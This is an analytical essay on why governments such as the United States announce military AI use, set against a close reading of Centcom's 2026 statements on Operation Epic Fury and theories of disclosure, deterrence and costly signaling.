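# Why governments publicize military AI use and what that signaling does

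## What governments announce about military AI, and to whom

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search surveillance images, summarize intelligence, propose targets, plan supplies and guide some weapons to their targets. Governments usually keep their targeting methods secret, because an enemy who knows a method can learn to hide from it. In recent years, however, several governments, including those of the United States and Israel, have told the public that AI helps their forces fight. Analysts offer four main explanations: the governments want to deter rivals, win support, present their strikes as precise, or shift responsibility for what the strikes do. Which explanation fits depends on what the official said and to whom, so it helps to start by reading one announcement closely.

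On February 28, 2026, the United States began Operation Epic Fury, an air campaign against Iran. On March 11, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of U.S. Central Command (Centcom), which commands American forces in the Middle East, said in a video that American "warfighters are leveraging a variety of advanced AI tools." Centcom's public affairs office released the video as *CENTCOM Commander Provides Update on Operation Epic Fury* (2026). AI takes up less than thirty seconds of the video, which runs for five minutes and fifteen seconds.

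### The statement of March 11

Cooper's main claim for AI was speed. He said that the tools help his staff "sift through vast amounts of data in seconds," that leaders can decide "faster than the enemy can react," and that work which once took hours or days now takes seconds. He did not say which work, but the claim is easy to believe for searching through images and reports. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cites a 2022 estimate by an executive of the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. Cooper offered no evidence that the whole process from spotting a missile launcher to destroying it now takes seconds.

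Almost three minutes before his remarks on AI in the video, Cooper said American forces had struck more than 5,500 targets, including over 60 ships, with "a variety of precision weapon systems." He never said how many of those targets AI had helped to find. News coverage put AI and the total closer together. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* opens with AI making the military faster and smarter and gives the total in the next paragraph. Two months later, an official did link AI to a target count. At an industry expo in May, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the operation had "leveraged Palantir's Maven Smart System" to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* (2026).

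Totals like these are weak evidence about AI in any case. CSIS says the first day's total of more than 1,000 targets was ten times what was possible before Maven. Cooper said the opening assault was nearly twice the scale of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had no such software. The two comparisons must use different baselines, and CSIS does not state its own.

Cooper also used the word "precision" on March 11, to describe weapons and again when he credited progress to "lethality, precision, and rapid innovation." He then cited AI as one example of achieving "lethal effects in entirely new ways." He made no precision claim, meaning an official claim that AI makes strikes more accurate or less harmful to civilians, though a listener could easily think he had. Israeli officials have made such claims about their own systems.

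"Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," Cooper then said, as well as on what not to shoot and when. This is a human-decision assurance, an official statement that a person, not the software, makes the final decision to strike. Cooper's version covers only the last step. He did not say how long a person spends on each decision, what that person sees besides the software's output, or how often anyone rejects a recommendation. Critics raise these points. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to secure control over AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

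Cooper did not name a system, give an error rate or link AI to a particular strike. Some of this is ordinary secrecy, as he indicated by limiting himself to examples that "aren't classified." But secrecy does not explain all of it, because the name Maven was already public, and Stanley presented the system that same month at a conference held by Palantir, which builds it.

Centcom may be silent about particular strikes because it doesn't know which ones involved AI. A day before the video, Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, published *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), about Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old Iraqi student whom an American strike killed in February 2024. When Airwars asked Centcom whether AI had played a part, a spokesperson answered that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process," and then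 that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes it had earlier tied to AI. However, Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, writes that the number of American strikes Maven has aided in Iraq and Syria remains classified, which suggests that somebody keeps at least a rough count.

### What the word "AI" covers

"Kill chain" is a military term for the steps from detecting a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* follows a fictional attack through six steps: data collection, surveillance, identification, selection, strike and assessment. One program notices unusual truck traffic at a disused community center. Another raises an alert when a phone enters the area, and a third translates a text message sent from it. A scoring program then rates the phone's owner seven out of ten for likely membership of the enemy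 force, which meets this army's threshold. An analyst has three minutes to check the evidence, skips part of it and confirms the rating. Airwars wrote the story as a warning, and it isn't evidence of how often real armies work this way. It does illustrate that "the AI" in an attack is usually many programs, with people between them.

Nearly all the software in that story consists of decision-support systems, which sort data and suggest targets or plans to people, who are meant to decide. Cooper was describing systems of this kind. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

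Maven Smart System, the American military's main system of this type, combines several kinds of AI. Centcom's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS. Computer-vision models, trained to recognize objects in images, draw a yellow box around a possible target in a video feed, and a person checks the label. A recommendation algorithm ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit the target by time, distance and fuel. The user orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, answer analysts' questions and draft possible courses of action. These parts can fail in different ways. The vision model may mistake a farm truck for a launcher, and the language model may write a summary with claims that appear in no source.

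The line between decision support and autonomy can also be thin. Rozouvan, in *Special Report*, for the defense publisher Janes, writes that parts of Palantir's platform can run automatically, so that a person approves a target and the software connects the sensor to the weapon. This still counts as decision support because a human approves the target, but the classification then depends entirely on that approval and how much thought goes into it.

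In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers and officials should name the specific system they mean, wherever they can, instead of saying "AI". They sort military AI into decision support, weapons, support for operations such as logistics, and office work, and argue that a criticism of one type often doesn't apply to another. The same is true of praise and reassurance. When an official credits "AI" with turning days into seconds, the time saved in searching an archive makes other systems called AI look better too. A promise that humans make the final decision addresses the fear of autonomous weapons, but it does little to reassure someone worried about decision support, where a human decides by design and the worry is that the human merely agrees with the machine.

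### Before and after the video

Centcom had discussed its use of AI before Cooper's video. In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, then the command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg in *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes* that algorithms from Project Maven had helped to narrow down the targets of more than 85 strikes in Iraq and Syria on February 2 of that year. They had also helped to find rocket launchers in Yemen and vessels in the Red Sea. She said the software helped find targets but did not verify them. She also volunteered that, in exercises, an AI recommendation engine "frequently fell short" of humans at proposing the order of attack or the best weapon. Two years later, with much more AI in use, Cooper did not give a program name, date, task or limitation, as Moore had.

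Officials sometimes decline to discuss military AI use that the press has reported. The Defense Department declined to comment after reports that American forces had used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, in the January 2026 raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro (Small Wars Journal, *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Maduro Venezuela Raid*, 2026). Claude's use in the Iran campaign also became public through a leak. By March 4 the Wall Street Journal had reported that Centcom used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios" (quoted in Olson, *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, 2026). The report was awkward for the government because President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude only hours before the strikes. Centcom declined to comment on specific systems, according to Firstpost.

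The command's first detailed confirmation found in this search came on March 5, when its spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, told Bloomberg that Centcom used "a variety of AI tools" to screen incoming data and flag points of interest for analysts. He said the tools do not make targeting decisions, and he declined to name them or their suppliers. *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026) cites anonymous sources who identified them as Maven and Claude. Cooper's phrase of March 11 is close to Hawkins's, but the video added a four-star commander's authority, a far larger audience and the comparison of days with seconds.

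Some have since claimed that American officials refused to confirm such use until the war. Rory Miller, a professor at Georgetown University in Qatar, makes a narrower claim in the Gulf Times' *The integration of AI in US military*. He writes that before the war, officials "always refused to say" whether AI was part of combat operations against Iran in particular. He cites no instance, and he adds that the military made no secret of using AI elsewhere in the region. The record supports only a narrow version of the claim. Centcom had acknowledged AI-assisted strikes on Iranian-backed groups in 2024, and it acknowledged AI in the Iran campaign six days before Cooper spoke. It kept refusing to name the systems, both before and during the week of the video.

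Cooper discussed AI again at a Pentagon briefing on April 16, during a ceasefire (transcript in Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*, 2026). While listing the teams he had met on a trip to the region, he mentioned troops "employing AI every single day" and added that humans "are always in the loop in this process." This was vaguer than his March statement, which had specified the decision to shoot. Moore had gone further than either statement in 2024, when she said that every step involving AI "has a human checking in at the end."

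### Channels and audiences

Cooper's video and Hawkins's interview are operational statements, in which an official describes a current or recent operation. Governments also stage demonstrations. CSIS describes public Pentagon demonstrations in which a user picks an AI-detected target, compares the available weapons and orders a strike. These show what the interface can do in a scenario the presenter chose, but not how it performs in smoke or against decoys. Strategy documents, such as the Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy, set out what a government intends, and officials write them for their own bureaucracy as well as for foreigners. In a rebuttal, such as Centcom's replies about al-Rawi, the government answers an allegation, so someone else has chosen the subject and the timing. Leaks are the hardest to classify because an unnamed source may be defying the government or speaking with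 its approval, and readers seldom know which.

The audiences are just as mixed. On April 16 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth spoke directly to Iran's military leaders ("we're watching you"). Allies are another audience. Miller recalls that Centcom's first chief technology officer called its lead in AI a "partnership mechanism" for relations in the region. For the public at home, the White House reposted one of Cooper's updates on the operation in *ICYMI* (2026) ("in case you missed it"). Leaders have also repeatedly tried to assure troops and the public that AI will not replace human decision-makers, according to Task & Purpose, an American military news site. Stanley's talk at the May expo reached industry. Around the time of the talk, the Pentagon released usage figures, including a peak of about 20 billion tokens (the fragments of text that language models process) in a day, but declined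 to give specific examples from the war.

Legislators can respond to government announcements with questions. Shortly after the video, more than 120 House Democrats wrote to Hegseth to ask what role AI had played in choosing targets and whether it had contributed to the bombing of an Iranian school, Common Dreams reported in *Did US Military Rely on AI Targeting for Bombing of Iranian School?* Officials can also inform legislators without informing the public. In May, Cooper invited senators to his headquarters in Tampa to see how targeting works, according to CBS News.

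An official can choose where to make a statement but has little control over who reports it. In April, Cooper mentioned AI briefly in a long trip report. The Indian news agency IANS built a story around his remarks, headlined *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*, and told its readers that they signaled a shift in how wars are fought.

### Why motive is hard to establish

Strategic disclosure is a government's deliberate choice to reveal some facts about a military capability, and withhold others, for political effect. Cooper's remarks could serve several purposes, so the text alone can't establish whether they qualify. "Faster than the enemy can react" could be meant for Tehran. The thanks to military families and the closing appeal to national pride suggest a domestic audience, and the promise about human decisions would make sense if the command expected questions about a bombed school.

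The video may also have more ordinary explanations. Reporters were asking about Claude that week, and if a commander says nothing, leakers shape the story. Cooper also likes new technology. He commanded American naval forces in the Middle East when they set up Task Force 59, the Navy's first unmanned and AI task force, in 2021. Another possible motive is funding. On March 9, two days before the video, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memo to make Maven a permanent budget program, which would bring it "stable funding," a phrase quoted in Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Nothing public connects the memo to the video, and the timing is weak evidence because such coincidences are common in any busy month.

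Better evidence would come from internal documents, such as the guidance public affairs officers received, drafts of the script, or the record of who cleared the AI passage for release and why. Officials sometimes state a purpose themselves, which is also evidence, but such statements deserve less weight because people prefer to admit to respectable motives. Cooper stated a purpose for drones in his written testimony of May 14, *Disruption, Change, and Opportunity in the Central Region* (2026), where he told senators that his command wanted to "leverage innovation as a deterrent" by fielding cheap attack drones. The testimony does not mention AI.

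Where such documents are missing, one can work out what officials would say under each motive and compare that with many statements. If Washington publicized AI mainly to frighten Iran, AI ought to appear in messages addressed to Iran, but Hegseth's opening remarks of April 16 boasted of better intelligence and more firepower without mentioning it. If the aim were to get money from Congress, it is odd that Cooper did not mention AI in his testimony. If the aim were to blame software for mistakes, Centcom would hardly have begun by denying any sign of AI in the strike that killed al-Rawi. Reassurance fits the statements best, since Hawkins, Cooper and Stanley each mentioned some form of human role when they praised the tools. But a standing instruction to press officers, drafted years ago and repeated out of habit, would produce the same pattern.

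Evidence of an announcement's effects does not prove that the official who made it intended them. A survey might show that hearing about AI makes citizens more willing to support a strike, or an intelligence leak might show that a rival changed its plans, even if the official intended neither effect. A government can also intend an effect that never occurs.

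## When revealing a military capability pays

Most scholarship on which weapons armed forces reveal and which they hide concerns submarines, bombers and missiles rather than AI. It is still a useful baseline for judging an announcement like Admiral Cooper's, because it sets out what a government should disclose, and when, to influence a rival.

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act by making it expect failure or unacceptable harm, so a weapon can't deter an opponent that has never heard of it. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life on earth if the United States attacks with nuclear weapons, but it has told nobody, and a rogue American general attacks. Thomas Mahnken, who heads a defense think tank, recounts in *Selective Disclosure* (2020) that the real Soviet Union fielded a rough equivalent, Perimetr, and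 did not disclose it for some time. He also quotes George Keyworth, President Reagan's science adviser, as saying "There's no deterrence in a black program," meaning a secret one.

### The price of telling

*Invisible Doomsday Machines*, by the political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long (2017), explains why governments keep such secrets anyway. Most weapons, such as a new tank, still work after the enemy learns about them. A clandestine capability is one that loses much of its value once an opponent knows how it works, usually because it exploits a weakness the opponent could repair. The paper's example is the alleged American effort to stop North Korean missiles before launch by cyber and electronic means. If North Korean engineers learned which weakness this effort exploited, they could fix it, and little or nothing of the capability would remain.

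A government gets no deterrence from a capability that exploits a rival's weakness if it keeps that capability hidden. If it demonstrates the capability, the rival may be impressed and then repair the weakness, and the government loses both the weapon and the deterrent. It could instead tell the rival "we can turn off your missiles" without revealing the method, but the rival has good reason to suspect a bluff.

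In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said, "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage." Work was promoting the Third Offset, a strategy for using new technology to offset the strengths of Russia and China. In November 2015, according to Breaking Defense (2015), he had said that the public would see some of the new technology but that some would be too secret to show. He did not explain in either remark how officials should decide what to reveal.

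Green and Long propose asking whether the owner can replace the capability and how quickly and cheaply the adversary could respond. A navy with five ways of finding submarines can risk revealing one. A software flaw may need only a patch, while a noisy submarine may have to be replaced. Their academic paper, *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), concludes that states are more likely to signal a secret capability when they could duplicate it and when the adversary's ability to counter it is in doubt.

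CANOPY WING meets neither condition for revealing a capability. According to East German intelligence sources, it was an American program of the early 1980s to interfere with Soviet command and control, including control of nuclear forces. Washington did not reveal it because it promised a large advantage in war and the Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily. The evidence for the program is thin, and Green and Long qualify their account with "allegedly."

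The American response to the loss of Korean Air Lines Flight 007 is the opposite case. After Soviet forces shot down the airliner in 1983 and Moscow lied about how it happened, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air defense communications to expose the lie. The ability to intercept that traffic was useful but hardly unique, and changing the procedures and encryption would have been expensive for a powerful Soviet service that disliked change. The purpose was to embarrass Moscow, which is closer to winning support than to deterrence. The two tests still apply, because they measure what a government loses by disclosing a capability, whatever it hopes to gain.

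### Submarines and stealth

Green and Long's main case is the American hunt for Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. Long summarizes it in *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), a podcast from International Security, the journal that published their article. In the 1960s the US Navy could track these submarines well. American leaders kept this secret because they believed the tracking would warn them of a major war in a way few other sources could, and they expected the Soviets to fix the problem once they understood it. Then John Walker, who led a spy ring in the Navy, revealed the secret. The Soviets built missiles with much longer range and moved the submarines close to home, where their own forces could protect them. The Americans needed years to recover part of what they had lost.

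By the 1980s they had recovered enough to talk about it, and this time admirals did so publicly, including in testimony to Congress. They had become confident that Soviet industry could not build truly quiet submarines even if it understood the need for them. One former official told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets "the mountain" of American military and industrial power and convince them it was too high to climb. Long judges the disclosure "fairly effective."

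The first half of this history is better evidence than the second, because the leak came against American wishes and a large Soviet change followed it. But the naval strategist James Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, notes that longer-range missiles allowed the Soviets to act on an old preference for defense, so some of the retreat to home waters might have happened without Walker's leak. For the 1980s, the account of the aim comes from the American side, and it is harder to say how the testimony itself affected decisions in Moscow, where leaders were also worried about a weak economy.

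Sometimes a government can postpone the choice between revealing and concealing a capability by showing what it does while misleading the rival about how it works. Green and Long's example is stealth, the design of aircraft that radar can hardly detect. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that stealth worked but fed them false technical information about it. In 1988 the CIA concluded that the Soviets knew enough to anticipate the threat but, as far as it could tell, had no system to counter it. Green and Long claim only that this "may have bolstered deterrence," which seems right, since nobody can observe attacks that were deterred. The advantage did not last indefinitely. In 1999 Serbian air defenses shot down an F-117 stealth aircraft, and Mahnken writes that luck, simple tactics and overconfident American planning helped them do it.

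Mahnken's history of the program also shows that domestic politics had much to do with when it was revealed, even though it is the standard example of disclosure for deterrence. On August 22, 1980, Defense Secretary Harold Brown announced a new technology that "alters the military balance significantly." (Work's recollection in 2015 that the Pentagon did not discuss stealth until 1989 was off by nine years.) Brown made the announcement during a presidential campaign, partly to deflect criticism of President Carter for canceling the B-1 bomber. The F-117 would also soon need a budget too large to hide. The Reagan administration, which had accused Carter's administration of playing politics with the secret, waited until just after the 1988 election to unveil the aircraft itself.

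Green and Long's two tests concern a rival that tries to counter a capability, but a rival or a third country may also copy it. *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (David Allison, Stephen Herzog and colleagues, 2020), an exchange in the same journal, discusses this risk. Under the two tests, a government should reveal a capability that is very hard to counter even if it is easy to imitate, and the government may regret this when the rival fields the same thing. Foreign engineers benefit just from knowing that something works in combat, because they no longer have to wonder whether they are wasting their time.

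### When to show it

Mahnken calls the deliberate use of such revelations selective disclosure, and his criteria put more weight on the character of the rival. He asks how much the rival cares about the capability, and he thinks China would worry most about anything that made its ballistic missiles obsolete or disrupted its centralized command. He also asks how the rival's bureaucracy would respond, and how quickly and easily the rival could produce a counter. Finally, he asks how easily the revealing state could move on to its next innovation, because being copied does less harm to a state with several follow-ups ready. Mahnken would also use disclosure to provoke a rival into wasting money, a separate aim from deterrence.

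Mahnken also describes how competing interests complicate American decisions about revealing capabilities. Program managers want publicity because success brings funding, while security officers are responsible for keeping secrets. Operators want to surprise the enemy with a new system, but they also want to train with it, which requires some openness. Mahnken thinks only the most senior officials can weigh these interests against each other, and that they will usually give more weight to the risks of disclosure than to its hypothetical benefits.

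Yet secrecy has drawbacks. It added perhaps 10 to 15 percent to the cost of the B-2 stealth bomber. In the 1860s the French army developed an early machine gun, the mitrailleuse, in such secrecy that it had little chance to work out how to use it, and the weapon made almost no difference in the war against Prussia.

Scholars disagree about when to reveal a capability, but Long and Mahnken both favor peacetime. Long argues that in an intense war, a state should simply use the capability. In a crisis, he says, a rival that sees it may back down, repair the weakness and return to the dispute two years later. He sees the greatest value in peacetime, when disclosure can steer a long competition and the gains are easier to lock in. Mahnken prefers peacetime partly because a new weapon is unlikely to override the political causes of a conflict that is already under way.

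In the CSIS report *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* (2024), Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu are more hopeful about crises. They built a mathematical model of how two states bargain when neither knows exactly how strong the other is. An aggressor and a defender compete over something they can't divide, as Washington and Beijing do over Taiwan, and each would rather avoid war. In this model, revealing a secret capability during a crisis can be rational in three situations.

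One case in which revealing a capability pays is when the weaker side has not noticed a large gap in strength. Revealing a new weapon can then take the place of a more direct show of force ("reveal to substitute"). This works only if the rival's intelligence services see the weapon and read it correctly, so the recommended approach is to combine the reveal with diplomacy.

In "reveal to reduce risk," the two sides are about equal and one of them is gambling. The idea draws on prospect theory, the finding in psychology that people who think they are losing take bigger risks. Revealing a new weapon is meant to shock the gambler into recalculating. Whether it would is questionable. The paper itself suggests that a Chinese gamble on Taiwan might come from palace intrigue or economic decline, and a leader who gambles for those reasons may care little about a better estimate of American firepower.

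The remaining case, "reveal to compensate," arises when a state performs badly in another war and rivals lower their estimate of its strength. Jensen and his coauthors predict that Russia, after its troubles in Ukraine, will show off new technology more than the United States will. This will be hard to test because President Putin had already unveiled several new nuclear delivery systems in March 2018, four years before the full-scale invasion. A rival who knows this logic might also take the new weapon less seriously, seeing it as a sign of embarrassment.

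Jensen and colleagues value revealing a capability because it gives the state time to negotiate. Long agrees that it does, but he thinks the state may lose the capability as a result. That loss may be worth accepting if the crisis ends in a settlement that the rival cannot easily reopen, but Long's objection is the stronger argument if the crisis only pauses.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

All this assumes the rival believes what it hears or sees. A statement that takes no effort or risk to make, whether true or false, is called cheap talk. Cheap talk can work when both sides want the same thing, as when two drivers agree which side of the road to use. It usually fails between rivals, because a weak state has as much reason as a strong one to claim strength.

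The economist Michael Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, showed how an action can be more convincing than a statement. Employers can't see how able an applicant is, and every applicant will claim to be able. But if education takes able people less effort, employers can infer ability from a degree even if the courses taught nothing useful, because a less able applicant would not find it worth the trouble. A costly signal between states works similarly. It is an action that others believe because a state without the capability or intent would not find it worthwhile.

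James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) brought costly signaling into the study of international politics and distinguished two kinds of signal. A leader sinks costs by spending up front, for example by mobilizing troops. A leader ties hands by making a commitment that would hurt him later if he abandoned it, such as a public threat that would embarrass him before his own voters. In the equilibria of Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind. Fearon wrote mainly about signals of what states want and whether they would fight for it. Signals of what their weapons can do have had less formal study, as Jensen and colleagues point out, but the same logic applies.

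For a capability, the condition is simple to state. A demonstration informs the rival when

cost to a capable state < benefit of being believed < cost to an incapable state.

Economists call this a separating condition because, when it holds, the two kinds of state choose differently and can be told apart. The numbers below are invented.

| Invented units | State that has the capability | State that lacks it |
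|---|---|---|
| Benefit if the rival believes it | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of a press statement | 0 | 0 |
| Cost of a convincing demonstration | 4 | 15 |
| Net result of demonstrating | +6 | −5 |

A state would issue a press statement claiming a military AI capability whether or not it had one, so a rival learns nothing from the statement. A rival can believe a demonstration, because only a state that has the capability gains from giving one.

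Green and Long's trade-off adds another cost. Suppose the capability is worth 20 in a future war, and demonstrating it creates a 40 percent chance that the rival will find a counter. The expected loss of 8 raises the capable state's total cost from 4 to 12, so demonstrating is no longer worthwhile. Neither state then demonstrates, and the rival can't tell a strong state hiding a capability from a weak state without one. Under Green and Long's two tests, demonstrating becomes worthwhile again if the state has a good substitute or the rival is slow to find a counter. With a substitute, the state might lose only 5, which reduces the expected loss to 2 and the total cost to 6. With no substitute but a slow rival, the chance of a counter might be only 10 percent, which also brings the total cost to 6.

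The condition also fails when faking costs too little. At a 1955 air parade, the Soviet Air Force flew its few M-4 Bison bombers in a way that made the fleet look much larger. In 1984, after three failures, the United States announced that an interceptor had destroyed a missile warhead in flight. According to Mahnken, the testers had illuminated the target so the interceptor's infrared sensors could find it more easily, and the test was part of a program to deceive Moscow. If faking costs the incapable state 7 in the example instead of 15, that state gains 3 by faking, and a suspicious rival will ignore the demonstration.

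A small cost will not make a signal credible either. The political scientist Kai Quek tested this in controlled experiments in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020). When senders sank costs or tied their hands, low-cost signals were no more credible than free ones, but credibility jumped when the cost was high. The separating condition implies roughly this, since a cost of 1 will not deter a bluffer who stands to gain 10.

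Quek also describes two other kinds of signal. Installment costs fall due in the future, like the upkeep of a foreign base, and in his experiments they raised credibility only when they were high. Reducible costs, which the sender incurs now but can recover by carrying out the threat, raised credibility even when they were low. The experiments tested threats and promises on people in a laboratory rather than on military staffs, so they offer limited guidance on whether a government would believe a claim about software.

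### Why software is hard to show

A government that wants to deter with AI starts at a disadvantage because foreign analysts can't photograph software. They could photograph China's DF-21D anti-ship missile when China paraded it through Beijing in 2015. Holmes recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's observation that Soviet warships in the Cold War looked formidable because they carried missiles, guns and antennae on their upper decks, while American ships had better weapons but looked dull because they stored them inside the hull. Luttwak called advanced weapons "black boxes" in peacetime because outsiders can't tell how well they would work, and with AI, outsiders can't see the system either.

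Using a capability in combat usually helps show how well it works. Nobody knew how effective stealth would be until the F-117 fought, above all in the 1991 Gulf War. But combat is a poorer demonstration of AI. From the 2026 strikes, Iranian officers could conclude that the United States can hit thousands of targets in a few weeks, but not how much of that rate came from software rather than from aircraft, satellites and a large staff of analysts. A state with plenty of analysts and mediocre software might achieve the same results. The strikes are therefore credible evidence of firepower, which is what deters, but they reveal little about AI. Officials have to assert that AI contributed, and they could do so whether or not it was true.

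Technical details would make a government's claims more convincing, but they would also help the enemy. If a vision model recognizes a missile launcher mainly by the proportions of its cab and the heat of its engine, an enemy who learns this can disguise a launcher as a farm truck, or build cheap decoys with the right cab and a heater inside to draw expensive missiles. Publishing an error rate would be less dangerous, but if the government broke it down by weather, terrain or type of target, the enemy would know when and where to hide.

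Disclosure can also expose other systems. *Dual Use Deception*, a study of how technology affects cooperation between states, argues that when a technology is closely integrated with the rest of a military and the civilian economy, a state that opens it up to prove compliance with arms control may reveal other capabilities too. Maven is a likely example, because a full explanation of how it found a target would expose some of its many data sources. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 brief from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, makes the related point that governments sending costly signals about AI policy must manage tensions between transparency, privacy and security.

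Only some military AI is a clandestine capability. An enemy who learns that an army uses software to search images quickly has little new to fix, because it already had to hide from cameras and faster searching only makes that more urgent. The army could also replace the software with more analysts, at some expense. Green and Long's tests therefore favor revealing that much. The particular features a model relies on are different, because an enemy may be able to exploit them within weeks. The army can retrain the model, and Mahnken's last criterion suggests that an army able to do so quickly could be more relaxed about disclosure, but it would first need to notice that the enemy was fooling the model.

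So the theory implies that governments should announce what AI achieves and keep quiet about how. Holmes similarly recommends that governments reveal what their weapons in general can do and conceal technical data about the equipment. This is practical for a long-range missile, because a government can let rivals watch the missile hit a ship from a known distance and keep the guidance system secret. It is much harder for software, because the data that prove the effect often also reveal how the software works.

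Work was already speaking about AI in this way in 2016. He said he was "absolutely certain" that deep-learning machines would improve American understanding of the Islamic State and of "how to target it precisely," Cheryl Pellerin (2016) reported for the Pentagon's news service in *Work: Great-Power Competition Aims for Deterrence, Not War*. He named no model, data or measure of precision. He was also predicting the effect, so he gave up nothing by saying it.

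### Does the theory fit what governments disclose?

American statements since then mostly follow the pattern, so on a first reading the theory seems to hold. Cooper and Stanley both credited software with results without saying how it produced them.

It is an easy test, however, because a military that gave no thought to deterrence would probably behave the same way. Mahnken's account of bureaucratic interests is enough to explain the pattern. Program managers publicize good news and security officers remove the specifics, so the public learns what a capability achieved but not how it works. Software companies add to the pressure for good news. In the International Security podcast, E.J. Herold, a former NATO official who also worked for IBM, said that the technology industry is not inclined to secrecy, though he found that firms learn quickly what defense clients need. Effects also make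 better headlines, which suits a government that mainly wants approval at home.

Long's theory has mixed results in harder cases. Long argues that a state in an intense war gains little from revealing a capability beyond what it gains by using it, yet Cooper made his statement in the second week of a major air campaign. The theory could still hold if he was also addressing China, for which the Iran war was a distant event in a peacetime competition. That is plausible, but nothing in the video supports it, and the theory is difficult to refute if one can always propose another audience for a statement.

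The theory also does not easily explain disclosures of weakness. Moore admitted that Centcom's recommendation engine often did worse than people, which an official trying to frighten an enemy would have left out. The admission may have made her other claims more believable, because someone who was only boasting would not admit to failures, and in that sense it was a mildly costly signal. But there is no evidence that she meant it as one, and candor is a simpler explanation.

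The theory also does not explain why Centcom refused to name Maven. The name was already public, so withholding it did not protect how the system works. A press office that habitually declines to discuss specific systems, or one that did not want to talk about Claude that week, would also refuse.

The most specific prediction is that if a government wanted AI itself to deter, it would look for evidence that a state with poor AI would find hard to fake. It could invite foreign attachés to an exercise, have them or other outsiders choose where to hide the targets, and let the attachés time the search. That would show what the system can do under fair conditions without revealing its software. A success would be convincing because the government would have risked embarrassment. Neither the American announcements of 2024 and 2026 nor the public demonstrations of Maven offered this kind of evidence.

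## Announcing AI to deter rivals

To deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, Washington might announce that new software lets its forces find and hit ships far faster than before. For this to work, Chinese officials have to notice the announcement and believe at least part of it. They then have to conclude that faster American targeting would make an invasion more likely to fail, which they may not do if they think they can jam the sensors or fool the software. Finally, their leaders have to care enough about the worse odds to decide against an attack they would otherwise have ordered. Outsiders can usually observe only the early steps, in what Chinese analysts write.

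### From announcement to decision

A rough formula shows what an announcement has to change. A rival attacks when

p × V > q × H + C

V is the value of winning to the rival, and p is the rival's estimate of its chance of winning. H is the harm the defender threatens in return, q is the rival's estimate of the chance that the defender would inflict it, and C is the loss from fighting whether or not the defender does.

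Deterrence by denial lowers p by persuading the rival that its attack will fail. Deterrence by punishment raises q or H by persuading the rival that it will suffer even if the attack succeeds.

In an example with invented numbers, a rival values winning at 100 and puts its chances at 60 percent. It expects losses of 30 from punishment and 20 from the fighting, so it attacks, because the expected gain of 60 exceeds the expected losses of 50. The defender then announces software that would cut the rival's chances to 40 percent if it worked as advertised. A rival that fully believed this would not attack, because its expected gain would fall to 40. A rival that thought the claim as likely false as true would put its chances at 50 percent and be indifferent, so the announcement deters only a rival that thinks the claim more likely true than false. If winning were worth 200, even a rival that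 fully believed the claim would attack, because a 40 percent chance of 200 is worth 80, which is still more than 50.

An AI announcement can therefore matter only to a rival that is already close to deciding against attack. Researchers at RAND, an American research organization, reached a compatible conclusion in a study for the Air Force. They found that marginal improvements in capability are rarely if ever decisive when deterrence fails, and they saw more danger in several technologies working together.

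Most American claims about conventional AI support deterrence by denial, since finding targets quickly and fielding many drones would both help to stop an invasion. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, argues that AI's speed and scale can also make threats of punishment more credible, because the attacker would suffer more and be less able to block the retaliation. But she adds that a threat deters only when the rival expects to be left alone if it complies. A rival may doubt this when the other side's machines could strike before anyone can halt them. In the formula, that doubt would lower the value of not attacking below zero, making an attack relatively more attractive.

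Timing also limits what an announcement can deter. Lonergan explains that, in the classic Western definition, deterrence has failed once force is in use. By that definition, Admiral Cooper could not have been deterring the war with Iran when he praised AI in the second week of the campaign. He might have been pressing Iran to stop, which scholars call compellence, or warning someone else. Russian strategists distinguish less sharply between deterrence and the use of force, and they treat deterrence as continuing during a conflict.

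### The American record

In November 2014 Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced the effort that became known as the Third Offset. The United States had twice before tried to offset larger forces with better technology, first with nuclear weapons in the early Cold War and then with stealth aircraft, precision weapons and satellites from the 1970s. In the two years after Hagel's announcement, Deputy Secretary Work made AI central to the new effort. He liked to call humans and machines working together "centaurs." The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research institute, gives the F-35 fighter as an example because the pilot's visor combines data from many sensors into one picture.

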